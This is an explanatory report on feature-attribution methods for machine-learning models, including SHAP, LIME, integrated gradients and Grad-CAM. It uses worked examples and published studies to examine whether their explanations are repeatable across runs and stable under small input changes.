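# Do explanation methods for AI models behave predictably?

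## What explanation methods do, and what it means for one to be predictable

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model and one of its inputs and returns an account of why the model gave its output. The account may be a list of influential words, a heat map laid over a photograph, or a paragraph of text. People want such accounts because the most accurate models (large neural networks and big collections of decision trees) are too complicated for anyone to read directly. Researchers call the field explainable AI, or XAI, and have proposed dozens of methods over the past decade.

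Explanation methods can reveal flaws that a model's accuracy does not, as an early case shows. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. An explanation of its prediction for one post showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

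That discovery would have been worth very little if a second run of the same method had picked out different words, or if the list had stayed the same after someone removed the headers and retrained the classifier. So it matters whether explanation methods are predictable, meaning that their explanations stay the same when nothing relevant changes and change as expected when the model bases its output on something different.

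### One loan decision

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a probability of repaying a loan. The average applicant gets 0.60, and one particular applicant gets 0.35 and a refusal. A feature attribution explains the refusal by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Debt | −0.20 |
| Missed payments | −0.12 |
| Income | +0.05 |
| Years in current job | +0.02 |

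Debt hurt this applicant most, and income helped a little. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and software usually draws their scores as a heat map called a saliency map.

The four scores sum to −0.25, which is exactly the gap between 0.35 and 0.60. Some methods guarantee this and some do not. The guarantee is called completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the applicant, $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $x'$ is the baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Some methods use many rows of background data instead of a single baseline, and replace $f(x')$ with the average output over those rows. Completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. Because of it, debt's −0.20 means that debt lowers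 the predicted repayment probability by twenty percentage points, where otherwise the score would have no clear units.

Completeness determines only the total, though. There are infinitely many ways to divide −0.25 among four features, and the methods differ in how they do it.

### How the main methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the **gradient**, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the slope of the model's output as only feature $i$ varies. For the applicant's debt, it measures how fast the probability would change if the debt were slightly larger. The gradient depends on the feature's units, so income measured in dollars gets a thousandth of the score it would get in thousands of dollars. **Gradient times input**, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, removes that dependence. For a linear model, it is the feature's coefficient times its value.

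Both scores use only the slope at the applicant's own input, and the model may be flat there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, gives the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, but by $x = 1$ the curve has levelled off and the gradient is only about 0.034. The feature therefore gets almost no credit, even though it produced the whole output. Similarly, an applicant's income might already be so high that a raise would make no difference.

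**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, deals with flat spots by measuring the slope all along the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The computer moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, takes the gradient at points along the way, averages the gradients for each feature, and multiplies that average by how far the feature moved. In practice 20 to 300 points are enough. On the curve above, the method returns 0.993, the full rise. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change in the output. The drawback is that somebody has to choose a baseline. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest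 a black image.

**SHAP** borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to split a team's winnings among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it with features as the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Software usually estimates it by filling in the remaining features from background data. With $d$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

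$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the full set of features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to a set that lacked it. The fraction in front is the chance that, if the features arrived in random order, exactly the members of $S$ would come before $i$. So the score is a feature's average added effect over all orders of arrival.

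For example, suppose a smaller loan model uses only income and debt, and its average output is 0.60. Filling in the applicant's income alone raises the expected output to 0.70, filling in debt alone lowers it to 0.45, and filling in both gives 0.50. If income is filled in first, it adds 0.10 and debt then subtracts 0.20. If debt is filled in first, it subtracts 0.15 and income then adds 0.05. Averaging over the two orders gives +0.075 for income and −0.175 for debt, which sum to −0.10, the difference between the applicant's output of 0.50 and the average of 0.60.

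The number of sets doubles with every feature, so twenty features give more than a million sets. For models built from decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP computes the exact scores quickly. For other models, the usual tool is Kernel SHAP, which samples some of the sets and estimates the scores from them by linear regression.

**LIME**, the method behind the newsgroup finding, also uses regression. It replaces the complicated model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a simple linear one:

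1. Generate many variations on the input. For text this means deleting random words, for an image greying out random patches, and for a loan inventing applicants with somewhat different figures.
2. Run the model on each variation $z$ and record the output $f(z)$.
3. Weight each variation by its closeness to the original $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
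4. Pick a small number of features and fit the linear model $g$ that makes the weighted squared error, $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$, as small as possible.

The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. The fitted line need not pass through the model's actual prediction, so LIME does not guarantee completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all possible feature sets recovers the exact Shapley values under one particular choice of weights. LIME uses different weights, which its inventors chose by judgement. LIME and Kernel SHAP both depend on random draws, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as one source of uncertainty in LIME's scores.

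**Grad-CAM** (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) explains the predictions of convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition over much of the 2010s. Each convolutional layer in such a network produces a stack of grids, and each grid marks where a learned pattern occurs in the photograph. Grad-CAM uses the last stack because its patterns are the closest to whole objects and still keep their place in the image. To explain a class such as "dog", it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid and averages it over the grid's positions to get the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the result over the photograph. The map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, and its values do not add up to the prediction.

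### An explanation as the output of a function

All these methods fit one form. An explanation $e$ is the output of a function of five things:

$$e = E(\text{model},\ \text{input},\ \text{method},\ \text{settings},\ \text{seed})$$

The settings include the baseline or background data, LIME's neighbourhood width and the number of samples. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed produces the same draws. Plain gradients, integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, and Grad-CAM make no random draws, so they don't need a seed.

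On this view, a method is predictable if its user knows how a change to any of the five will affect $e$, so $e$ can change and the method still be predictable. Sarpong and Commey work through a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores become 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. The model and the input stay the same, and anyone who knows the formula and the baseline can predict the new scores. Someone reading the scores cannot do this if a software package picks the baseline by default and they never learn which one it was.

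The remaining changes raise separate issues, and each needs its own name.

| Name | What changes | What should happen to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Only the seed | It stays the same |
| Stability | The input, slightly, with the prediction unchanged | It stays nearly the same |
| Responsiveness | What the model relies on | It changes to match |
| Agreement | The method, or the model for another one trained on the same task | No single right answer |

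It is reasonable to expect an explanation to be stable only under input changes small enough that the reasons for the prediction have presumably stayed the same. If an applicant's income falls while her savings rise, for example, the model may give her the same probability for different reasons, and the explanation should then change.

There is no correct level of agreement between explanations, because two methods may measure different things. For example, a slope at a point and a share of a total can rank the features differently. Two models may also reach the same predictions in different ways, and then identical explanations would be a bad sign.

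### An unsettled vocabulary

Other authors use different terms for these properties, and often use the same term for different properties. *Unifying VXAI*, by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), is the best guide to this confusing terminology. They searched the literature up to January 2025 for automatic ways of evaluating explanations, found 362 papers that proposed an original measure or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

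Authors in that literature variously use "continuity", "stability" and "robustness" for what this report calls stability. Some who say "stability" also include variation between repeated runs, which this report calls repeatability. "Consistency" is more ambiguous. Some authors use it to mean getting the same result on repetition. Others extend it to explanations of different models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues reject that extension because different models may well have different reasons for their predictions. Lundberg and Lee use the word for a rule about responsiveness, which is close to the opposite of staying the same. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's score must not fall.

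"Sensitivity" also has more than one meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a desirable property: a method is sensitive if it gives a nonzero score to a feature that alone changes the prediction. Other papers use it to measure how much an explanation changes after a small change to the input, so a high value is a fault. Readers therefore need a paper's definition of "consistent" or "sensitive" to understand a claim that a method is either.

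Of the survey's 41 groups, 18 directly concern whether an explanation matches the model's real reasoning, and only two concern whether it comes out the same when repeated. Few of the measures have a threshold for what counts as good.

### Why a predictable explanation can still be wrong

Faithfulness is whether an explanation matches the model's real reasoning, and it is different from all four properties in the table. A program that returned the same picture of a cat for every model and every photograph would be perfectly repeatable and stable, and two copies of it would agree completely, but it would be useless. Dembinsky and colleagues give a similar example of an explanation that names the same concept whatever the input.

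Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some widely used methods produced saliency maps that looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that traces outlines and has no access to any model. A person judging by eye could easily accept the outline of a bird as an explanation of why a network had recognised a bird.

Testing for responsiveness rules out the cat picture and the edge detector, since neither changes when the model does. But responsiveness is not enough either, because a program that scrambled a model's internal numbers into a random-looking pattern would respond to every change in the model and explain nothing. Agreement between two methods doesn't show that they are right, since they can agree because they share a flaw. And a faithful method can fail on stability if the model's slopes differ sharply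 between one applicant and the next, because a gradient that reports those slopes accurately will vary just as sharply.

Researchers study predictability instead of testing faithfulness directly mostly because nobody has the right answers to check explanations against. If a heat map for a bird photograph highlights the branch and not the bird, the model may be relying on the branch or the method may be at fault, and we can't tell which from the map alone. Researchers have devised scores meant to measure faithfulness, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that such scores can be statistically unreliable, so rankings of methods based on them may not be trustworthy.

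Repeatability, by contrast, takes only two runs to test, though failing the test proves much more than passing it. If one run puts debt first and the next puts it last for the same model and applicant, at least one of the two lists is wrong.

### Measuring how similar two explanations are

Every test of predictability compares two explanations, and the result can depend on the measure used. For example, one explanation might rank features A to E as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in order of importance, while another ranks them as 4, 2, 3, 1, 5, swapping A and D.

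**Spearman rank correlation** compares the whole order. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, with 0 for no relation. When there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. The differences here are 3, 0, 0, 3 and 0, their squares sum to 18, and $\rho = 1 - 108/120 = 0.1$. By this measure the two explanations have almost nothing to do with each other.

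**Top-k overlap** is the share of the $k$ most important features that two explanations have in common. If the top three features are A, B and C in one explanation and D, B and C in the other, they share two of three, so the overlap is 0.67. The **Jaccard index** divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, which here is two divided by four, or 0.5.

The overlap of 0.67 is barely better than chance, because two random choices of three features out of five share 60% on average. The Spearman figure of 0.1 is also close to its chance level of 0, so the two measures conflict much less than they seem to. The overlap also depends heavily on $k$. For the same pair of explanations, it is 0 at $k = 1$, 0.5 at $k = 2$ and 1 at $k = 4$. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both $k$ and the total number of features.

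**Straight-line distance** takes into account the size of the scores, which ranks leave out. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of scores. If A and D, the two features that swapped, have scores of 0.50 and 0.10, the distance is about 0.57. If all five features are nearly tied, and A and D have scores of 0.203 and 0.200, the same swap gives a distance of about 0.004. The Spearman correlation is 0.1 in both cases, even though the scores barely change in the second.

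Measuring the distance between two explanations makes sense only when both use the same scale, as two runs of one method do. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work, and 24 of them said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME's scores are the coefficients of a fitted line, while SHAP's are shares of a probability. The interviewees instead compared which features ranked highest (21 of the 25), the direction in which each one pushed the prediction (19) and the order of the top features (18). They typically looked at the top five to ten features.

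Top-k lists usually rank features by the size of the score and ignore its sign. One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial. An overlap score would record these as a match even though they contradict each other. Krishna and colleagues therefore also proposed stricter measures. The strictest, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also uses, counts a feature only if it is in both top-k lists, at the same rank and with the same sign.

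Researchers often compare saliency maps using measures of **image similarity**, usually the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. Tests of responsiveness change the model and treat low similarity between the old and new maps as a good sign. However, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated random noise minimizes the expected magnitude of the SSIM score. A method that produces grainy maps will therefore score low whatever happens to the model, so its noise can be mistaken for responsiveness.

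## Running the same method twice on the same prediction

Suppose a bank refuses an application and runs the same explanation software twice on the same model and application, changing only the random seed. The two lists of reasons should match. Plain gradients always give the same list, apart from rounding, and so does TreeSHAP if the background data stay the same. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which are popular because they work on any kind of model, may give different lists because they depend on random draws.

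### Where chance enters

LIME's main source of randomness is the set of variations on the input that it samples, usually called neighbours, and a different set gives slightly different coefficients. Chance also affects which few features LIME shows. LIME usually selects them with LASSO, a regression that penalizes the size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trace how LASSO makes this selection. It adds features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with whatever the regression has not yet explained. If two candidates are nearly tied, a new set of neighbours can change which one enters first. Every later choice depends on the features already selected, so the rest of the list may change too.

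*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes another source of randomness when LIME is used on tabular data. LIME's software sorts each number into a bin, such as an income band, and samples bins. To query the model, it has to turn each sampled bin back into a number, which it picks at random from within the bin.

Kernel SHAP samples both feature sets and background rows. With ten features it can evaluate all 1,024 possible sets, but with sixteen there are 65,536, so the software usually samples some of them. Each extra background row requires more queries to the model, so users often draw about 100 rows from the training data, and a different 100 would give slightly different averages.

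### Why close scores swap places

Suppose two features have true scores of 0.10 and 0.08, and each run estimates both with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.02. The estimated gap between them then averages 0.02 and has a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{2} \approx 0.028$. The features come out in the wrong order whenever the estimated gap is negative:

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.02}{0.028}\right) \approx 0.24$$

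Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. So about 24% of runs put the wrong feature first. Four times as many samples would halve the errors and cut this share to about 8%. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 36% of pairs with the original number of samples and 14% with four times as many.

Repeatability therefore depends on the gaps between scores as much as on the noise. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, turn this into a measure. They run a method 50 times, treat each feature's scores as a distribution, and measure how far the distributions of two features overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a gap of $\Delta$, their separation is

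$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 as they move apart. For the two features above, it is 0.55, rising to 0.81 with four times as many samples. As Conti and colleagues added more features within the same range of true scores, fewer of the top ranks remained reliable. Explanations will therefore tend to be less repeatable for a model with many moderately important features than for one with a few dominant features.

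### Repairs to LIME and what they cost

Instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME, according to *Green LIME* (2025). In 2019, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* tested for this by running LIME repeatedly on one data point and counting how often each feature appeared in the explanation. Zhou and colleagues did the same with a model that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one tumour, using 1,000 neighbours and listing five features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists.

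Explanations were much less consistent in the second medical example, where a neural network predicted sepsis from 600 features covering 24 hours of intensive-care records. Over 20 runs on each of two test cases, the top feature matched in only 37% and 31% of pairs of runs.

The obvious remedy is to draw more neighbours, but each one requires a query to the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *BayLIME* that their image classifier could process only about 100 neighbours within a limit of 20 seconds per explanation. Three runs with that many neighbours gave three noticeably different explanations of the same photograph of a Bernese mountain dog.

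It is also hard to know in advance how many neighbours are enough. S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, decides this with a **stopping test**. At each step of LASSO it compares the two leading candidates, whose estimated correlations with the unexplained remainder are $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$. It accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{n}}$$

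where $n$ is the number of neighbours, $s^2$ is the variance that a single neighbour contributes to the difference, and $Z_\alpha$ is the cut-off for the chosen confidence (1.645 for 95%). The factor of 2 allows for the noise in a repeat run as well as in the present one. If the gap is too small, S-LIME draws more neighbours and starts again. A gap half as large as the test requires calls for four times as many.

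On the sepsis model, S-LIME named the same top feature in every run, but it was allowed up to 100,000 neighbours, whereas ordinary LIME had used 1,000. Without a limit, it could keep adding neighbours forever, because two equally important features will never pass the test. On the tumour data, where the limit was 10,000, fifth place still went to either of two features with nearly equal effects.

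BayLIME starts instead from **prior knowledge**, such as LIME's explanations of similar cases or a map from Grad-CAM. In a simplified case with one feature, its score is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + m}\,\mu_0 + \frac{m}{\lambda + m}\,\hat\beta$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior score, which counts as $\lambda$ data points, and $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the new neighbours, which counts as $m$. If the prior counts as 300 and the new neighbours as 100, the prior gets three quarters of the weight, and the noise between runs shrinks to a quarter of its former size, whether or not the prior is right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". Without any prior information, BayLIME was no more repeatable than LIME.

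DLIME, a 2019 variant, removes the random draw by fitting its linear model to existing training rows near the input. It needs access to the training data, and it can approximate the model being explained badly where few rows lie nearby.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found a cause of this instability that is specific to LIME's weights. LIME makes each neighbour of a photograph by greying out about half of its regions at random, and gives a neighbour with $k$ greyed regions the weight $\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$. At the default width of $\sigma = 0.25$, a neighbour with one greyed region has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. If the photograph has 20 regions, a neighbour with 10 of them greyed has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and only about two draws in 100,000 have one greyed region or none. Almost every neighbour therefore has a negligible weight. LIME's final regression also includes a penalty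 that pulls coefficients towards zero, and this penalty outweighs the data. As a result, the scores are all close to zero, and their order depends largely on which neighbours were drawn. On 100 photographs, the top 20 regions from different runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 neighbours.

GLIME draws neighbours in proportion to their weight, so all of them count equally. It converges to the same answer as LIME, and Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 neighbours. The default width calls for caution, however, because by their formula each region stays visible with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is 0.9999999 at $\sigma = 0.25$. If the formula is taken literally, 400 neighbours would nearly always be 400 copies of the original photograph, and a regression on identical copies gives the same answer every time but provides no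 information about the model. The improvement is more credible at $\sigma = 1$, where each region stays visible with probability 0.73 and GLIME still needs fewer neighbours than LIME.

### Five runs of SHAP

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that two runs of SHAP on the same prediction can rank entirely different features highest, even though Shapley values have one exact answer for a given model, input and background. In the paper's opening example, a neural network gives a German loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One run's top three features are the loan amount, existing credits and the loan's duration. Another run's are savings, the checking account and credit history.

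The study covers four datasets and five kinds of model, and uses 100 background rows, as SHAP's official tutorials often do. For each person, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed, ran SHAP five times with newly drawn background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The results for one model, a neural network called FT-Transformer, were as follows.

| Dataset | People | Features | Run pairs with a different top three | Run pairs with a different leading feature |
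|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

A change in the third-ranked feature may matter little to an applicant. But for 67.7% of the people tested on Give Me Some Credit, the five runs did not all agree on the most important feature.

To judge how large such differences are, Hwang and colleagues built random reference scales. For rankings, they take one order of the features and shuffle it mildly, so that an order with $m$ pairs out of place has a probability proportional to $q^m$, with $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The reference value is the average difference between two such shuffles, and they count the pairs of runs that differ by more than its lowest value. This calibration makes no difference for the top three features, because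 replacing one of them already gives a Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) of 0.5, which is above the threshold (0.298 for German Credit). The percentages in the table therefore show how often the top three changed.

For straight-line distance, the reference is calculated by randomly dividing a total score of 0.4 among the features, with most of it going to the top third. The share of run pairs above this reference rounds to 0% for every dataset and model. But the reference is so high that two features can trade places without exceeding it. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a reference of about 0.125, while swapping two features' scores of 0.10 and 0.08 moves the explanation by only 0.028. A bank that monitored its explanations this way would miss such changes in the reasons it gave applicants.

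Explanations generally varied more between runs when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 than when it was above 0.9 or below 0.1. On Give Me Some Credit, though, several models' explanations varied as much or more for confident predictions. Only 6.7% of the people in that dataset fell seriously behind on their payments, so a confident prediction that someone will pay may be close to the average prediction. The explanation's scores would then be small, with small gaps between them. The study describes this cause as plausible but does not establish it.

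Repeated runs agree more often with more background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of run pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. But even with 100 rows, one run over the 9,000 people in the test set took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

Hwang and colleagues used seeds to control the draw of background rows, but the software's seed for sampling feature sets has no effect when Kernel SHAP samples them, so they do not attribute all the variation to the background. The background is the likely source on the three datasets with ten features or fewer, because Kernel SHAP could cover every feature set there. When they used all the training data as background, disagreement on Diabetes fell to roughly zero. On German Credit, where Kernel SHAP sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 feature sets, the top three features still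 changed in about 9% to 13% of run pairs for the neural networks. They also ran general-purpose SHAP on the tree models, so none of their figures apply to TreeSHAP with a fixed background.

Other studies of SHAP range from almost no variation between runs to almost no agreement, and the number of samples probably explains much of the difference. On two of the four datasets that Conti and colleagues used, SHAP's scores were practically identical across 50 runs because the sample was large. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), repeated runs of Kernel SHAP on text classifiers had an average rank correlation of only 0.16. Those runs used 25 to 200 samples, far too few to cover the possible sets of words. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports results in between. Sampling noise made the order of 11% of feature pairs unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200, compared with 87% when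 the model was retrained.

### Repeatable explanations that are still wrong

Fixing the seed makes LIME or Kernel SHAP give the same explanation on every run, provided the seed controls every random draw, but it does not reduce the error. In the example of the two close scores, 24% of seeds give the wrong order, and an analyst who fixes one of them will see the same wrong order every time. A fixed seed helps an auditor reproduce an old explanation, but it also hides the noise from anyone who might have noticed it by running the software again.

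Compressing the background has a similar drawback. Instead of drawing 100 random rows, a user can run K-means, an algorithm that sorts the training data into 100 clusters, and use the centre of each cluster as a background row. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. They also compared the results with explanations that used the full training data as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed in 89% of comparisons when the background rows came from K-means, but in only 6% when they were drawn at random. The K-means percentages for the other models were similar, from 78% to 90%, but some of the neural networks had slightly different outputs in the runs being compared, so the background may not account for all of their difference.

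Someone who judged the two approaches only by repeatability would choose K-means, but on this dataset K-means usually gives a different top three from the full data.

### Settings that change the question

Calling the K-means explanations wrong assumes that the full training data are the right comparison. Hwang and colleagues point out that a different background defines a different set of Shapley values. In the earlier loan example, the refused applicant's scores summed to −0.25, the gap between her 0.35 and the average of 0.60. If the bank compares her with approved applicants instead, and their average is 0.80, her scores must sum to −0.45, and the ranking of the features may change. Both explanations can be correct, since one explains why she fell below the average applicant and the other why she fell below those who got loans.

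A random sample of rows from the training data differs from the full data only by chance, so drawing more rows brings the answer closer to the one the full data would give. K-means centres represent a somewhat different group, and repeating the run won't correct for that.

Tan and colleagues show that changing LIME's reference value, the colour or number that replaces a hidden feature, also changes its explanation of the same prediction. For example, if LIME blacks out parts of a photograph, it may miss the importance of a black object, because blacking it out changes nothing.

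LIME's kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood, has a similar effect. On the earlier curve $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, a very narrow neighbourhood around $x = 1$ gives a slope of about 0.03, roughly the gradient there. A straight line fitted evenly to the range from 0 to 1 has a slope of about 0.73. The feature looks unimportant with the narrow neighbourhood and important with the wide one, even though neither explanation contains sampling error.

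A wider neighbourhood also makes LIME more repeatable, because points that are further apart determine a slope more precisely, but the linear model then fits the original model less well. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) measured this trade-off in *OptiLIME*. Their method lets the user set the required fit, such as reproducing 90% of the variation in the model's outputs, and then searches for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it. On a laptop, the search took 123 seconds for one person's prediction and 147 for another's. Where the model curves sharply, the widest acceptable neighbourhood may still be narrow, and the user must then accept either unstable scores or a poor fit.

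### Reporting more than one run

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of several explanations instead of a single one. Their report for the German applicant, whose lists had nothing in common, looks like this:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
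| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

They call a feature stable if it makes the top three in at least four of the five runs, and none does here. This applicant is an extreme case, since the median applicant in the dataset has three stable features. Five runs are also too few to establish whether a feature is stable, because one that makes the top three half the time has about a 19% chance of passing the four-in-five rule by luck.

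Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two measures of how consistent LIME is between runs. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index puts a 95% confidence interval around each feature's coefficient in every run and records how often the intervals from two runs overlap. They tested the indices on a credit model built from the records of 56,311 Italian borrowers, where running LIME ten times and calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds. The overlap test is lenient, however. Noisier runs have wider intervals, so two correct 95% intervals overlap about 99% of the time however noisy the runs are, and the index can be high even when the coefficients vary a lot. Visani and colleagues also warn that LIME's explanations can be consistent from run to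 run and still be far from the model.

The length of the list can also vary if the software shows as many features as it takes to cover, say, 80% of the total score. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) gives a condition under which the length is likely to stay the same. Suppose the listed features exceed 80% by at least $\delta$, and fall short of it by at least $\delta$ without the last one. The length then stays the same with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if the variances of the listed scores sum to no more than $\varepsilon\delta^2/2$. For three features, a margin of 0.05 and 95% certainty, each score's standard deviation would have to be below about 0.005. The result is only a rough guide, since the proof assumes that the scores vary independently and also that they sum to 1, but noisy scores that always sum to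 1 cannot all be independent.

Significance tests check this more directly by estimating how many of the top ranks would survive a repeat run. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) applies such tests to explanations of neural networks trained on five datasets, including census, banking and cancer records. In the best case, the tests confirmed the order of the top six features. But at a 5% error rate, they failed to confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. For those inputs, the software needs to draw more samples before it has a sound basis for naming a main reason.

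## Small changes to the input that leave the prediction alone

A loan applicant might report her income as $52,000 on one form and $52,100 on another. If the bank's model predicts the same repayment probability for both, most people would expect the same explanation too. Even methods that make no random draws often produce different explanations in cases like this.

### Why the explanation can move when the output does not

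The usual measure of stability is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, within a small neighbourhood:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\,\le\,\epsilon}\ \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of scores for the input $x$, and $x'$ is any other input within a distance $\epsilon$. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposed this ratio as a test of explanation methods. A high value means at least one tiny change to the input has a large effect on the explanation. No particular value counts as good, partly because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies $L$ by ten.

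The ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input can be huge even when the output stays the same. Suppose a model's risk score is the larger of two numbers, one for debt and one for missed payments, so that $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. An applicant with 0.500 for debt and 0.499 for missed payments has a risk score of 0.500 and a gradient of (1, 0), which attributes the risk entirely to debt. If the two numbers become 0.499 and 0.500, the risk score is still 0.500, but the gradient is (0, 1), which attributes the risk entirely to missed payments. Each input changed by 0.001 and each component of the gradient by 1, so the ratio is 1,000. The ratio has no upper limit, because swapping the two numbers changes the gradient by the same amount however small the difference between them.

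Many image networks contain a vast number of such creases. They use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the network's output is a surface of flat pieces joined without gaps. The slope changes abruptly at each crease.

Smooth models can behave similarly. A small step $\delta$ changes the output by about $\nabla f \cdot \delta$ and the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the surface curves. If the step follows a contour line, the output barely changes, but the gradient may still turn sharply. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give this analysis and add that images are especially vulnerable because they have so many inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, and invisible changes to each can add up to a large effect.

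### The first measurements

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched the small neighbourhood around each input for the change that most altered the explanation relative to its own size. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their explanations differed considerably between neighbouring points. In one photograph of a bull mastiff, a nearly invisible change lowered the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient map looked completely different.

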